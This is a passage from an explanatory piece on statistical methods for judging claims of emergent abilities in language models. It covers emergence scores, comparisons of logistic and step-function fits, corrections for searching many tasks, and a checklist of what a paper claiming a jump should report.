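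Ruan and colleagues then tested four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. For the two non-arithmetic tasks, they fitted S-curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, they used fewer weak models because many of the 47 already scored close to 100%. The predictions were accurate on all four tasks and much better than predictions based on compute. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in advance, and the curves stayed accurate for models released later, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

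This is good evidence that apparent jumps can be smooth when enough models fill the gaps. It is less informative about the invented case because none of the four is a two-choice test, and the method needs some weaker models that already score slightly above chance.

Finally, the developer has to match the models' training data and fine-tuning. Models in the same family can differ in more than size. According to Wei and colleagues' list, DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model with 7.1 billion parameters on 199 billion tokens and the one with 70 billion on 1.34 trillion. Size rose tenfold between the two, but compute rose 66-fold. In the invented case, the developer could retrain the 70-billion-parameter model with the largest model's data and fine-tuning. If it then scored 80%, size would not be the main cause of the jump.

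### The emergence score

The makers of BIG-Bench used a formula to find jumps automatically. Schaeffer and colleagues call the result the emergence score, while others call it breakthroughness. With the models in order of size and y as their scores,

emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the difference between neighbouring scores. The sign is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest score, and negative otherwise.

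In the invented case, the steps are 1, −1, 2 and 38 points. Their squares are 1, 1, 4 and 1,444, so the median is 2.5 and its square root is 1.58. The range is 40 points, which gives a score of about 25. The table compares this with other sets of scores:

| Accuracies in order of size | Emergence score | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 51, 50, 52, 90% | 25 | 2.1 |
| 50, 53, 49, 52, 90% | 12 | 2.1 |
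| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90% | 4 | 4.0 |
| 50, 51, 50, 52, 65, 90% | 20 | 3.2 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 90% | Infinite | 2.0 |

The first two rows differ only by noise that is normal for a 200-item test, yet the emergence score falls by half. When most of the models are guessing, the typical step between them is noise, so the score mainly compares the total rise with that noise. A longer test would usually increase the score even if the models stayed the same.

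The fourth row adds a model between the two largest. It scores 65%, so the rise is more gradual than it looked, but the emergence score only falls from 25 to 20 because the size of the largest steps doesn't affect the median. The formula also uses model size only to order the models, so a rise over one doubling in size counts the same as an equal rise over ten doublings.

Linearity is a companion to the emergence score that uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median. With five models, it is 4 if all steps are equal and 2 if one step makes up the whole rise. Noise at the bottom of the curve barely affects it, but like the emergence score, it ignores the spacing of the models. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* reports that the two scores were not enough to classify tasks and supplements them with visual inspection of the curves. Schaeffer and colleagues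 say that the emergence score only suggests emergence, and they supplemented it with Wei's hand-made labels. The emergence score is useful for choosing tasks to examine, but it is not a statistical test.

### Testing for a break

One way to test for a break is to compare a logistic curve that starts at 50% with a step function:

logistic: accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(−k × (log₁₀ N − m)))

step: accuracy = 0.5 below a size T, and 0.5 + h above it

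The logistic curve and the step function each have two adjustable numbers, k and m for the curve and T and h for the step. With k = 6.0 and a midpoint of 236 billion parameters, the logistic curve gives accuracies of 50, 50, 50, 52 and 90%. The step function gives 50, 50, 50, 50 and 90% for any T between 70 and 400 billion. Both sets of values differ from the actual scores by much less than the noise in those scores.

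Predicting a model that was left out of the fit is usually a stricter test, but here it doesn't help:

| Model left out | Actual score | Logistic curve predicts | Step function predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 8 billion | 50 or 51% | About 50% | 50% |
| 70 billion | 52% | Anything from 50 to about 70% | 50 or 90%, depending on T |
| 400 billion | 90% | Anything from about 50 to 100% | 50%, or a step of unknown height |

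The two curves either agree or make no definite prediction, and a very steep logistic curve is practically the same as a step.

Statisticians often compare curves with the AICc, which combines a measure of poor fit with a penalty for adjustable numbers:

AICc = −2 ln(likelihood) + 2K + 2K(K + 1) / (n − K − 1)

K is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points, and a lower score is better. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies this score to changes between the layers of a network. Unless a step function scores at least 4 points lower than an S-curve, the paper reports that the data are consistent with both.

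With five models, the result depends more on the researcher's modeling choices than on the data. When each model counts as one data point, the logistic curve in the invented case beats the step by only 0.3 points, so the data are consistent with both. If the researcher also lets the logistic curve level off below 100%, it has three adjustable numbers and its penalty grows from 10 to 30. The step then wins by about 20 points, although neither curve fits the scores noticeably better than before. If the starting level is adjustable too, the curve has four adjustable numbers and the formula divides by zero.

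Curves with built-in breaks need even more models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) notes that one such curve has five to seven adjustable numbers and needs at least five model sizes. Five is a bare minimum, since a curve with five adjustable numbers can usually pass through five points exactly, which leaves nothing to test. The paper had only three sizes of Qwen3.5 and fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes instead. It took the imperfect fit of most lines as a sign of jumps, but this is very weak evidence because noise in any of the three scores would also make a line fit imperfectly.

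*TasteVal* used more models to test whether AI progress at planning experiments had changed pace. For every release date with at least three models on each side, it fitted separate lines before and after the date and calculated how much better they fitted than a single line (the F-statistic). It placed the break at the date with the largest F.

Choosing the best of many dates makes a large F more likely by luck. For one of the researchers' two measures, the largest F was 7.2. With a dozen models and a date fixed in advance, anything above about 4.5 would be significant, but resampling gave a p-value of 0.12, so they kept the single line. For the other measure, they concluded that the trend had changed in December 2025. The invented family can't be tested this way because only one of its models lies above the supposed break.

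A poor fit to a straight line does not establish a jump, because progress can speed up smoothly. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI capabilities, it compared a straight line and a line with one bend to several smoothly accelerating curves, including a quadratic and an exponential. More flexible curves can also predict new models less reliably. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted curves to the highest accuracy that fine-tuned models typically reach with a given amount of compute. An S-curve fitted about as well as a more flexible curve and was better calibrated on models not used in the fit.

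A researcher can test a claimed jump by deciding in advance how steep a curve can be and still count as smooth. In the invented example, a logistic curve that goes from 10% to 90% of its rise over a tenfold increase in model size passes within about one standard error of every score. A curve that takes a thirtyfold increase does not fit. The five models therefore show a fairly steep rise, but they do not rule out every reasonable smooth curve.

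### Searching many tasks

The calculations so far assume that the developer tested one task. Suppose a researcher searches 200 tasks with 100 items each, and the largest model guesses on all of them. The chance of 60 or more correct answers on one task is 2.8%, so the model will score at least 60% on about six tasks by luck. If the smaller models scored near 50% on those six, each would look like the start of an emergent ability.

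To keep the risk of even one false success among the 200 tasks below 5%, the researcher can require 68 correct answers out of 100 instead of 59. However, this misses many real but small leads. Retesting the six tasks on 100 new items each works better. If the model is guessing, there is only about a 16% chance that any of them reaches 60% again. Doubling the length of every test from the start would also help, since on average fewer than one of the 200 tasks would then reach 60% by luck.

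Ranking tasks by emergence score also selects for tasks on which the small models' scores happen to be close together. If four small models guess at random between two answers on each of 200 tasks, their scores will be at least as close together as those in the invented case on about five of the tasks.

Even a search of a million combinations of task, metric and model family cannot explain the 90% accuracy itself. If the models were guessing, the chance that any combination would show 180 of 200 items right would still be far less than one in a billion.

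### Checks and reporting

| Check | Artifact it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | A rise due to the luck of the items | A wrong baseline |
| Test without the essential input | Cues in the wording | A preference for one option |
| Swapped options | A preference for one letter or position | Other shortcuts |
| Margins and item-level plots | Hidden progress, opposed groups of items | Progress that does not yet affect the answers |
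| Full-text scoring | Failure to answer with letters | Other difficulties with the form of the question |
| More and newly written items | Small leads over chance, memorized answers | An unusual training run |
| More seeds | A lucky or unlucky run | Different training data at different sizes |
| A model of intermediate size | A wide gap that makes a gradual rise look sudden | A steep rise within the smaller gap |
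| Matched data and tuning | Effects of the training recipe | An effect of size that works only through lower loss |
| Retest of selected tasks | False jumps from a search | Flaws shared by the old and new items |

*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the series of models, the questions and the scoring rule as parts of the definition of an ability. A paper that claims a jump should therefore report:

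- the size, training tokens, compute, data and fine-tuning of every model
- the number of training runs at each size, with the score of each run
- the number of items, how many templates or passages they come from, and whether they could have been in the training data
- the share of items for each correct answer, and every model's score without the essential input
- the exact prompts, how many the researchers tried, the order of the options and the answer format
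- the log probabilities of both options on every item
- how many tasks, metrics and model families the researchers searched, and their rule for calling something a jump
- for a claimed break, the smooth curves they compared and the steepest curve they would still have called smooth, chosen before they saw the results
- for a claim of human-level accuracy, who took the test, how many people there were and under what conditions they worked
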